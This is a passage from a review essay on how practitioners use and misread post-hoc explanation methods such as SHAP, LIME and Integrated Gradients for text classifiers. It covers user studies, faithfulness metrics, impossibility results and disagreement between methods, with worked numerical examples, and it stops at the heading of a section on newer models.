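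### Data scientists who misread the tools

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), a study of industry professionals, noted that researchers had built many explainability tools but knew little about how practitioners understood them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested practitioners' understanding of two such tools. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset, a trained model and one of the tools. Five got SHAP, and six got a generalised additive model (GAM), an interpretable model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, with software to plot the contributions.

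The data came from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers built in common problems for the participants to find. For instance, they changed the age to 38 for 10 percent of the high earners, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average, which produced an obvious spike at 38 in the charts.

Participants noticed an average of only 2.5 of the six problems, and four of the 11 noticed the one with age. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Several trusted the tools partly because they were popular and publicly available. By contrast, two participants made little use of their tool, including one who became sceptical after failing to understand how SHAP calculated its scores.

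Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists with the same data and tools, and all of them had access to a tutorial. Only 5.6 percent accurately described what the score axis represented in the charts that explained single predictions. Another 16.4 percent were partly right, and 54.6 percent did not understand it at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the correct answers in the data.

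The researchers also showed about half of the respondents charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly less confident that the explanations were reasonable or less willing to deploy the model.

People who were more confident that they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). GAM users were more accurate and more confident than SHAP users. People with more machine learning experience read the charts better but were slightly less convinced that the explanations were reasonable. If the same holds for text, a sample of specialists like that of Dhaini and colleagues might be harder to satisfy than ordinary practitioners.

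This study used census data, and its charts looked quite different from text with coloured words. Coloured words in a film review are probably easier to follow than a chart of age and marital status. But the colours also represent SHAP scores, which a reader could just as easily mistake for probabilities.

### Measuring satisfaction

*Metrics for Explainable AI* defines satisfaction as the degree to which users "feel that they understand" the system or process, so explanations can satisfy people who do not understand them. The paper recommends separate tests of what users actually understand and how well they perform with the system.

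Its eight-statement questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, began with nine candidate statements. At a meeting of explainability researchers, 35 people rated each one as essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. The team dropped a statement about irrelevant details because many raters found it confusing. They then checked whether the answers were consistent, using a measure called Cronbach's alpha:

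α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ²/σₜ²)

Here k is the number of statements, σᵢ² is the variance (spread) of the answers to statement i, and σₜ² is the variance of the total scores. If the answers to different statements are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is 0. If all the answers rise and fall together by equal amounts, alpha is 1. The scale's alpha was 0.86, which is high. This shows that answers to the statements tend to rise and fall together, but it doesn't show that people who score highly understand anything.

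The team also tested whether the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers rated explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. They gave good explanations an average score of 42.75 and bad ones 30.00, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p < 0.08, when the usual threshold is 0.05). The bad explanations were also very bad, with irrelevant details and outright errors. Eight statements rated from 1 to 5 give a maximum score of 40, so the volunteers presumably used another version of the scale. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) is a later journal version of this work.

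None of the six teams that studied practitioners or expert users reports using the scale. Dhaini and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked about degrees of help, and Lakkaraju and colleagues asked about likes and dislikes. Kaur and colleagues measured confidence and used an existing questionnaire about trust. Habiba and colleagues collected problems instead of ratings, as did Côté and colleagues. The groups therefore can't be compared on a common score.

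### Satisfied by an empty explanation

A newer experiment shows more clearly how satisfaction and usefulness can differ. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) recruited 189 members of the US public online and asked them to choose the best age for imaginary people to start drawing Social Security, the US state pension. Participants practised on ten cases, then took a test with ten more.

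During practice, everyone saw the best answer after each attempt. A third got no explanation. Another third got "placebic" explanations, which sound like explanations but add no information, such as a statement that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The last third got useful explanations, such as that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. The researchers wrote these themselves, so the experiment did not test SHAP or any other explainability method.

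On the test, people who had received useful explanations were wrong by an average of 2.52 years per choice, compared with 3.05 years for those with empty explanations and 2.87 for those with none. The difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant. The advantage of useful explanations over none was significant when the researchers compared the bonuses participants earned for accuracy, but not when they compared average errors.

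Participants then rated their satisfaction with the AI assistant on a seven-point scale. The two groups with explanations gave almost the same ratings, and a statistical test indicated that any difference was smaller than half a point (p = 0.048, only just significant). Satisfaction was also almost uncorrelated with participants' performance on the test.

The results were less clear for other kinds of satisfaction. When people rated how well the practice had prepared them, or how much the explanations had helped them understand, Shymanski and colleagues could show neither that the two groups differed nor that they were the same. People who did better on the test gave higher ratings on both questions, so the ratings contained some information. The researchers also expected empty explanations to be more satisfying than none, but found no significant difference in satisfaction with the practice.

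This result does not apply directly to practitioners, because the participants knew little about pensions and had no expertise in machine learning. Shymanski and colleagues cite evidence that experts' ratings are more informative. But Kaur and colleagues found overconfidence among data scientists as well, so expertise protects against it only partly.

People may also judge an explanation by qualities they can see. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), participants rated counterfactual explanations in 30 scenarios. The explanations that satisfied them were usually those they rated feasible, consistent, complete and trustworthy, and neither too simple nor too complex. A person can give all these ratings without knowing whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

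### Why the results differ

The difference in wording could explain much of the gap between the two main results, because a method can help significantly without being sufficient. SHAP, for example, may help a developer find some errors but still be too slow, or too hard for a client to read.

In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, the share of respondents who would count as dissatisfied depends heavily on how much help they would consider "sufficient". Excluding the two "not applicable" answers, six of 32 respondents (19 percent) would be dissatisfied if they required at least moderate help, and 17 of 32 (53 percent) if they required significant help. The second figure is within the range of 48 to 89 percent that chance alone would allow around the 73 percent reported by Dhaini and colleagues. Some people might require even more, since a method can help significantly without doing everything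 they need.

The interviewees and survey respondents also used explanations for different purposes. Most of the experts interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues worked in industry and wanted to justify or explain outputs to other people. Most survey respondents were academics, and 21 of the 34 had produced explanations at least partly for other machine learning researchers and practitioners, who are easier to satisfy than clients unfamiliar with SHAP values. The complaints that Habiba and colleagues and Côté and colleagues collected about non-technical audiences support this explanation, though no study has compared the two audiences directly.

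Selection may have pushed the results further apart. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge selection bias, but they also asked about only one recent project, and respondents may have chosen one that went well. Dhaini and colleagues asked about methods more generally, and their specialists may have been harder to please.

The survey also covered a wider range of methods than the interviews. Nine of the 34 respondents had also used an interpretable model in the same project, and may have credited the post-hoc method with some of what they learned from the interpretable model. The survey was probably also more recent, as its ethics approval number suggests a date of 2025 or later.

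The interviews by Dhaini and colleagues remain the most relevant evidence on practitioners who work with language models, because no other study concentrates on text. The favourable survey is a good reason not to read "insufficient" as "useless", but it included only six practitioners from industry, so it is weak evidence that they are satisfied. The recurring complaints are more informative than either percentage. People in several fields, using different kinds of data, had trouble judging whether an explanation was correct and conveying it to someone else.

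| Study | Participants | Type of data | What the researchers asked or measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhaini and colleagues | 15 experts, mostly from industry | Text | Whether methods are "sufficient" for the expert's goals | 11 of 15 said no |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 34 users of post-hoc methods, 6 from industry | Not reported | How much the method helped | 26 of 34 said significantly or moderately |
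| Lakkaraju and colleagues | 26 doctors and policy researchers | Medical and financial, no text mentioned | Likes and dislikes | All 26 liked gaining some understanding; 24 disliked not knowing an explanation's accuracy |
| Habiba and colleagues | 14 practitioners from 11 companies | Mixed, none clearly text | Practices, challenges and trade-offs | 10 of 14 had trouble communicating with non-technical people |
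| Côté and colleagues | 42 interviewees, 36 kept for analysis | Mixed; data problems with an identifiable type involved tables or images | Quality problems of all kinds | One person reported using explanations in production to increase trustworthiness |
| Kaur and colleagues | 11 data scientists observed, 197 surveyed | Table of census data | Confidence and understanding | High confidence among the 11; 5.6 percent of survey respondents accurately described the score axis for single predictions |
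| Shymanski and colleagues | 189 members of the public | Pension scenarios in tables | Satisfaction and test performance | Useful and empty explanations equally satisfying; better performance with useful ones |

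## Unfaithful explanations

According to Dhaini and colleagues, practitioners valued faithfulness and simplicity most in an explanation. One academic interviewed for the study wanted an explanation that "actually reflects what the model does". Many users doubt that they get such explanations. Some practitioners distrusted scores that made no sense to them, and most of the experts interviewed by Lakkaraju and colleagues disliked not knowing how accurate an explanation was. Experiments and proofs show that these doubts are reasonable.

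### How attribution goes wrong on text

LIME and SHAP delete or replace words to see how the output changes, and the altered texts are often unlike anything in the model's training data. For example, one altered copy of the review "The ending is not as good as the book" might read "The is good the". The model still returns a probability for this text, and the tool uses it to score the words of the original review, even though that probability may have little to do with how the model handles real sentences.

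Integrated Gradients has a similar problem, although it doesn't delete anything. It computes the model's gradients at points between an all-zero baseline and a word's embedding, and the point halfway to the embedding of "good" probably doesn't correspond to any word.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for faithfulness. An explanation's scores should predict the effects of a stated kind of change to the input, and the model should have been trained to handle inputs changed in that way. The paper argues that perturbation-based methods fail the training condition. Gradient-based methods fail the prediction condition, because the effects of tiny changes do not match those of the larger changes people care about. Developers could meet the training condition by training on texts with words masked out, but they would have to change the model as well as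 the explanation tool.

Giving each word one score also hides interactions, such as the one behind the +0.05 for "good" in "not good". Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, give a more natural example, a negative film review with the phrase "very little positive". Most of the methods they compared tended to highlight "positive" or a nearby word instead of the whole phrase. (Nobody checked that the model actually relied on the phrase, so the example says more about plausibility than faithfulness.)

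Finally, the scores depend on settings that users may never look at. The table shows how much each word in "not good" contributes to the probability of "positive". For the second row, suppose that SHAP replaces words with a filler instead of deleting them, and that the classifier's probability is 0.7 for "good" with a filler, instead of 0.9 for "good" alone. The last two rows show SHAP estimates from ten random orders of adding the words, a common shortcut for long texts.

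| Method and settings | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, deleting words | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| SHAP, replacing words with a filler | −0.35 | −0.05 |
| LIME, with more weight on copies close to the original | −0.57 | −0.07 |
| LIME, with equal weights | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| SHAP from ten random orders, six with "good" first | −0.52 | +0.12 |
| SHAP from ten random orders, four with "good" first | −0.38 | −0.02 |

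"Good" has a positive score in three rows and a negative score in the other three. Every row is correct for its settings, but a user who sees only colored words cannot tell which settings produced the colors.

### Proofs that scores have limits

Better settings cannot remove all of these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are "complete" and "linear", including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

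Suppose a user wants to know whether slightly increasing a feature would raise the model's output, and guesses the answer from the score. The theorem is that for any guessing rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct guess among models for which the answer is yes, and specificity is the lowest among models for which the answer is no. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which is already at the limit. So in the worst case, no rule for reading the scores is better than guessing.

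For example, if a model has only one feature, completeness alone fixes that feature's score as the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. One model's output might rise steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Another's might rise to 2 and then fall, passing through 1 at the input. The feature gets a score of 1 in both models, but increasing it further raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

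The theorem assumes that features vary continuously and that the baseline includes values outside the neighborhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces, which neural networks can represent. On text, SHAP usually treats each word as either present or absent, so the theorem does not directly apply.

Still, two words are enough to create a similar problem. Another classifier could give the empty text 0.5, "not" 0.05, "good" 0.55 and "not good" 0.1. Its Shapley values are −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good", the same as the original classifier's. But deleting "good" from "not good" lowers this classifier's output to 0.05, while it raises the original's to 0.4.

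Worst cases may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both for predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output and for identifying whether the feature mattered. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method did well on images. The researchers recommend choosing a specific question and then testing the model directly. Someone who wants to know how "good" affects the output for this review can delete the word and run the model again. This is good advice for a specific question, but it is less helpful to someone who doesn't yet know which words to ask about.

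Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues proved a different limit for transformers, the design behind most current language models, in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024). A transformer combines information from tokens using attention weights that always sum to 1. If a text consists only of the word "perfect" repeated, the weighted average, and therefore the output, is the same for any number of repetitions. An additive model adds a fixed amount for every word, so its output would change with each repetition. No transformer can therefore match an additive model on all texts, except in trivial cases such as a model whose output is constant.

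The proof holds for any number of layers but leaves out positional embeddings, the numbers that encode each token's position in the text. With them, a transformer could in theory count the repetitions. The team argues that networks of a realistic size could not learn to do this for all texts. To check, they trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, with positional embeddings, on artificial texts in which each word added a fixed amount to the log-odds. The models' outputs stayed almost constant as "perfect" was repeated.

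LIME needs to approximate a model only near one text, so this result does not show that its scores for that text are bad. But the team also found that additive scores can be improved on. Their own method, SLALOM, gives each word two scores and models the output, in log-odds, as

Σ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

SLALOM assigns each word a value vᵢ, which is the output the word would produce alone, and an importance sᵢ, which determines its weight relative to the other words. In tests that deleted up to ten random words, SLALOM predicted the new outputs with up to 70 percent less error than the closest competing method.

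Even SLALOM cannot represent the "not good" classifier, which outputs 0.4 for "not", 0.9 for "good" and 0.1 for "not good". SLALOM's output is a weighted average of the words' values, so for "not good" it must lie between 0.4 and 0.9.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes that there are similarly good models that rank the features differently. For example, "dull" and "boring" often appear in the same reviews, and one classifier may rely more on "dull" while an equally accurate one relies more on "boring". A ranking faithful to one will then be unfaithful to the other.

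### Measures of faithfulness

Nobody has a list of a model's true reasons to compare an explanation with, so researchers usually change the input and see whether the output changes as the explanation would suggest. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give formulas for two common measures:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

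sufficiency score = s(x) − s(R alone)

Here x is the full text, R is the set of top-scored words, and s is the probability the model gives to the class it predicted for the full text. Suppose the model classifies "not good" as negative with a probability of 0.9, and the top-scored word is "not". Deleting "not" lowers the probability of negative to 0.1, so comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Keeping only "not" gives a probability of 0.6, so sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

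A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the prediction depended on the chosen words, and a low sufficiency score, meaning that those words are nearly enough to produce the prediction by themselves. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) points out that a negative sufficiency score means the model is more confident when it sees only the top words. If the tool had chosen "good" as the top word, comprehensiveness would have been 0.3 and sufficiency 0.8, so "not" scores better on both measures.

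The scores are hard to compare across models. For example, the classifier that ignores "good" gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 when "not" is present and 0.5 otherwise. Its prediction depends only on "not", so the sufficiency score is a perfect 0, but comprehensiveness is only 0.4, half that of the original classifier.

The results also depend on how many words count as top words. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* therefore uses the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. A deletion curve goes further by removing words one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and plotting the probability after each step. The average drop over K steps is

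(1/K) × Σ [ s(x) − s(x without the top k words) ]

where k runs from 1 to K. If "not" goes first, the probability of "negative" goes from 0.9 to 0.1 and then to 0.5 for the empty text, an average drop of 0.6. If "good" goes first, it goes from 0.9 to 0.6 to 0.5, an average drop of 0.35. The larger drop is better.

Another measure, infidelity, uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It compares the change in output that the scores predict with the actual change:

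infidelity = average of [ total score of the deleted words − ( s(x) − s(x′) ) ]²

Here x′ is the text after the deletion, and lower is better.

A model randomization test checks whether an explanation depends on what the model learned. Researchers replace the trained model's internal numbers with random ones, explain the same text again, and compare how the two explanations rank its words by importance. They can use Spearman's rank correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. A ρ close to 1 is a bad sign, because it means the ranking barely changed even though the randomized model has learned nothing. A low ρ shows only that the explanation depends on the model, not that it describes the model correctly.

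*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests attribution methods on models that should not have linked any particular word or position to a label. A method that still favors certain words or positions is probably biased itself.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a classifier gives the review "Superb, not bad" a 0.95 probability of being positive. One explanation tool picks "superb" as the most important word, and another picks "not". The classifier gives "superb" alone 0.90, "not" alone 0.40, "not bad" 0.80, and "superb, bad" 0.50.

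| Top word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |
| "not" | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 |

The metrics correctly rank different words first, since deleting "not" weakens the positive prediction most (comprehensiveness), while "superb" is almost enough for that prediction on its own (sufficiency).

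SHAP and LIME can trade places in the same way. The next table shows the drop in the probability of "negative" after deletions from "not good", along with the drops that the two tools' scores predict. (The figures come from unrounded scores.)

| Words deleted | Actual drop | SHAP's prediction | LIME's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| "not" | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| both | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

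If all three deletions count equally, infidelity is 0.082 for SHAP and 0.054 for LIME, so LIME is more faithful. But some researchers measure faithfulness by whether the scores add up to the total change in output. SHAP's scores do so exactly, while LIME's are off by 0.23. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that complete methods pass this test trivially. SHAP's formula guarantees the right total, so passing doesn't show whether its scores for individual words are accurate.

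A measure can also favor methods that resemble it. In a deletion test on BERT by Leemann and colleagues, where lower is better, LIME scored 0.024 and SHAP 0.026, compared with 0.557 for Integrated Gradients. LIME and SHAP work by removing words, as the test does, so some of the gap may come from the choice of test.

Such conflicts also occur outside invented examples. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) found that measures disagreed when applied to classifiers for tabular data, which left users unsure how to choose the most faithful explanation. Newer papers on language models often report several measures together. For instance, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies four measures to six models, though with only seven prompts.

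Shanklin and colleagues argue that we should expect conflicts, because "faithful" does not specify what an explanation should be right about. Highlighting a word could mean that the prediction depends on it, that it is enough for the prediction, or that deleting it would change the output by a certain amount. Each meaning requires a different test.

They suggest choosing the measure to fit the use. For example, US lenders must give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed picking these with a version of Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues worked out which measure of faithfulness this procedure implies, and found that the lending setting justifies some of the choices in the procedure but leaves others open. This seems better than looking for a single correct measure. However, it requires practitioners to state exactly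 what their explanations mean, which a SHAP plot does not specify.

### Tests on newer language models

Huang and Chan tested eight attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients but not LIME or SHAP, mainly on two small open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The tasks included classifying film reviews and writing free text. To avoid deleting whole words, they used "soft" measures, which keep each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score and otherwise set it to zero. They then measured how far the probabilities for the next token moved, using the Hellinger distance:

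H = (1/√2) × √( Σ (√p − √p′)² )

Here p and p′ are a token's probabilities before and after the change, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. H is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two sets of probabilities have no overlap. The measures are

soft sufficiency = max(0, H₀ − H₁) / H₀

soft comprehensiveness = H₂ / H₀

where H₀ is the distance after zeroing every token, H₁ is the distance when high-scoring tokens tend to stay, and H₂ is the distance when they tend to go. Higher is better for both.

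Huang and Chan found a serious flaw in how other researchers had been using these measures. A method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text, so it looks better on soft sufficiency even if it ranks the words badly. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average and Integrated Gradients kept only 18, so the random scores did better on soft sufficiency, by 0.132 to 0.089. To correct this, they raised each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method kept the same expected share of the text.

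With the correction, all eight methods beat random scores on soft sufficiency, averaged over the five datasets. Results for soft comprehensiveness were much worse. On one model, three of the eight methods did worse than random scores. On the other, Integrated Gradients tied with random scores at 0.499, and even the best method, Huang and Chan's own Grad-ELLM, reached only 0.520.

Most methods were better than random only when more than half of the text was kept or removed. This is worrying for practitioners who read only the few highest-scored words. Huang and Chan do not know whether the methods rank those words badly or whether the models need more context to do the task. They also ran Integrated Gradients with 16 steps instead of the usual 20 to 300, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

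Tests of explanations for generated text can also make a faithful explanation look unfaithful. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes the input sentences that an explanation picks out, has the model answer again, and checks whether the new text still supports the original claim. It may often do so, because a model can write plausible text from what it learned in training. If someone asks about Marie Curie and supplies a biography, the model might state her birthplace correctly even after the relevant sentence is removed. An explanation that correctly identified that sentence as the one the model originally used would then fail the test.

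### Uneven faithfulness across groups

An explanation method could be fairly faithful on average but less faithful for some people than for others. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, tested this with six methods, including SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, on GPT-2 and four BERT-type models. Many of their texts were pairs that differed only in gendered words, such as "She takes her to a hospital" and "He takes her to a hospital". They converted others to text from a tabular dataset on criminal reoffending.

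One study compared explanations for male and female texts on seven measures. Four measured faithfulness, and the rest measured complexity and robustness (how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly). Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and training run, 72.4 percent showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance. In 54.8 percent, the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect.

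Which gender was disadvantaged depended on the model and the measure. Differences were most common when the task was to identify gender. On the reoffending data, 63 percent of runs still showed a significant difference in comprehensiveness or sufficiency scores.

To test whether biased training data was to blame, the team trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on only the gender-identification pairs, which were perfectly balanced. More than 80 percent of these runs showed significant differences, so the team concluded that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the problem.

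The measures might also contribute to the differences. Suppose a classifier is 99 percent sure of the gender in every sentence, but when it sees no gendered word it gives "male" a probability of 0.6 and "female" 0.4. An explanation that correctly picks out "he" has a comprehensiveness of 0.99 − 0.6 = 0.39, while one that correctly picks out "she" has 0.99 − 0.4 = 0.59. The two explanations are equally faithful, but the second scores much higher. This could partly explain why the differences were greatest on the gender-identification task. It is still worth checking explanations separately for each group, but a gap in scores is not always a gap in faithfulness.

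### More faithful explanations may not be more useful

Researchers test faithfulness far more often than they test whether explanations help people. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to sort 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. They found that 56 percent claimed to evaluate faithfulness and only 11 percent included a user study.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people predict an image classifier's output. They recruited 1,150 people online and showed them images with the model's predictions. Some participants also saw an explanation from one of six attribution methods. All participants then had to predict the model's output for new images, without explanations. A method's usefulness score was the accuracy of participants who had seen its explanations divided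 by the accuracy of those who had seen none.

Explanations helped with two of the three tasks. One was to work out how a model told huskies from wolves, which it did by relying on the background. The best method for this task, Grad-CAM, scored 1.34, meaning that participants were about a third more accurate. The other was to learn how a model distinguished two families of leaves. No method helped with the third task, which was to understand why a model confused two kinds of fox.

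Faithfulness did not explain these differences. The researchers measured it with deletion curves and found a weak, possibly negative relationship with usefulness. On the two tasks where explanations helped, the least useful methods were among the most faithful.

This is good evidence that a better deletion score does not guarantee a more useful explanation. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because deletion curves are a flawed measure of it, as Colin and colleagues acknowledge. The participants were members of the public looking at pictures, and a developer debugging a text classifier may depend more on exact scores than they did.

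Other evidence suggests that the popular tools are not unusually bad. In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) compared explanation methods on sentiment analysis, intent detection and topic labeling, and found that Shapley values and LIME could be both more faithful and closer to experts' own explanations. Practitioners who use SHAP or LIME on a text classifier may therefore not be much happier with another attribution method.

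### Whether unfaithfulness causes the dissatisfaction

Unfaithful explanations probably account for some of the dissatisfaction, but the evidence is indirect. They can bother only practitioners who notice or suspect that they are unfaithful. The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues and the experiment by Kaur and colleagues suggest that many practitioners would do neither.

Uncertainty about whether an explanation is faithful may matter more than unfaithfulness itself, because someone who cannot tell whether a score is right has a reason to be dissatisfied even when it is. A more faithful method would not help this person much without a convincing way to check it, which is hard to provide because the measures of faithfulness conflict. Dhaini and colleagues similarly suggest that inconsistent measures hold back adoption, because practitioners "rely heavily on accurate metrics". This is their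 interpretation. They do not report hearing it in the interviews, and most of the survey's respondents had not used such metrics.

An experiment could test whether practitioners are dissatisfied because explanations are unfaithful or because they know the explanations are unfaithful. Researchers could build a text classifier that follows a known rule, give practitioners explanations that either match the rule or don't, and tell only half of them how faithful their explanations are. If the other half are equally satisfied with both kinds of explanation, then unfaithfulness alone does not lower satisfaction.

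## Methods that disagree, and no agreed way to check them

A practitioner who doubts an explanation can check it against a second method, but the two often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The team also measured how much popular methods disagree and asked people how they choose between conflicting explanations.

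### What practitioners count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues found their interviewees by emailing the explainability groups, and related mailing lists, of three US companies in technology and finance. All 25 used methods such as LIME, SHAP or gradients in their daily work, and 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction. People who work on text may do this less often. Dhaini and colleagues' counts for SHAP and LIME do not show whether any of their 15 experts used both. Someone who runs only one method will not see another method contradict it, so disagreement is unlikely to be the reason that person is dissatisfied.

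The interviewees mostly looked at the five to ten features with the largest scores. Twenty-one called this set the most critical information in an explanation and considered two methods to disagree when their sets differed. Nineteen also looked for differences in sign, 18 for differences in order, and 16 for differences in the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial. A bankruptcy counted toward the denial in the first and against it in the second, and the interviewee would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation.

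Almost nobody minded if the scores had different sizes, and 24 of the 25 said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) gives an example from tabular data, where SHAP's scores are in units of probability but LIME's are in probability per standard deviation of a feature, so comparing them would be like comparing a price with a price per kilogram.

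### Measuring disagreement on "not good"

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Two compare how the methods rank any chosen set of features. One of these uses Spearman's rank correlation, and the other uses the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order. The remaining four compare each method's top k features by absolute score.

The "not good" classifier shows how these four work. Occlusion, the simplest attribution method, removes one word at a time and measures how the probability of a positive label changes. That probability is 0.1 for "not good". Removing "not" leaves "good", with a probability of 0.9, so "not" scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Removing "good" leaves "not", with a probability of 0.4, so "good" scores 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. SHAP scores "not" −0.45 and "good" +0.05.

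| Measure | Share of the top k words that are | Occlusion and SHAP, k = 1 | Occlusion and SHAP, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | in both lists | 1 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | in both lists, at the same position | 1 | 1 |
| Sign agreement | in both lists, with the same sign | 1 | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | in both lists, at the same position and with the same sign | 1 | 0.5 |

The two methods agree on the top word but disagree on "good", which made the text look more negative according to one and slightly more positive according to the other. A user who reads only the top word would miss this disagreement.

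Occlusion and SHAP measure different things, so neither is wrong. Occlusion measures the effect of deleting a word from the full text, while SHAP averages the word's effect over all orders of adding the words.

LIME can give either answer, depending on how it weights the texts. With equal weights, it matches SHAP here. As the width σ shrinks toward zero, the empty text counts for less compared with the one-word texts, and the scores approach occlusion's −0.8 and −0.3.

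*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement between two methods is informative only if they use the same baseline and alter the input in the same way, among other conditions. If they compute different quantities, "it would be strange if they agreed". This is right, but few users will know which quantity their tool computes.

### Disagreement on a news classifier

Krishna and colleagues then applied LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and three simpler gradient-based methods to models for tables, text and images. The text model was an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads words in sequence. It sorted news items into four topics and got 91 percent of test items right.

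The team set k to 11, a quarter of the words in the average text. Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. Two random rankings of 44 words would have an average rank agreement of 1/44, or about 0.02, so some pairs may have agreed only slightly more than expected by chance.

Rank agreement is a very strict measure, however. Suppose one method ranks four words A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, C, D, A. Their rank agreement is 0, although they chose the same words and three of the four moved by only one place. Krishna and colleagues also propose a softer version:

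weighted rank agreement = (1/k) × Σ (1 − |difference in rank| / k)

The sum over the words in both lists is 0.625 in this example. The paper describes the news result as disagreement on more than 90 percent of the top features. This overstates the disagreement, since many of those features could be in both lists at different positions.

The methods still disagreed a lot on the less strict measures. Over all words, LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were about 0.4 to 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's were about 0.2 to 0.4. Gradient-based methods agreed better with each other. Two of the simple ones had a feature agreement of 0.61, compared with about 0.25 for random lists. Random sampling probably explains little of the disagreement, because the team used 500 altered copies of each text for LIME and Kernel SHAP after checking that more copies would not change the scores much.

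Methods disagreed more on text than on tables. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of features, but they saw no drastic change across tables with 7 to 128 features.

The size of the units may matter more. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and another gradient-based method scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001. (The methods differ as well as the units, so this is not a clean comparison.)

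Something similar may happen with words and phrases. *Explanation Bias is a Product* cites an earlier study, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), which found that methods preferring different kinds of words often still chose words from the same phrase. In "the ending", for instance, one method might highlight "the" and another "ending". A reader could reasonably take this as agreement that the ending mattered, but all four top-k measures would count it as disagreement.

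### Disagreement on newer models

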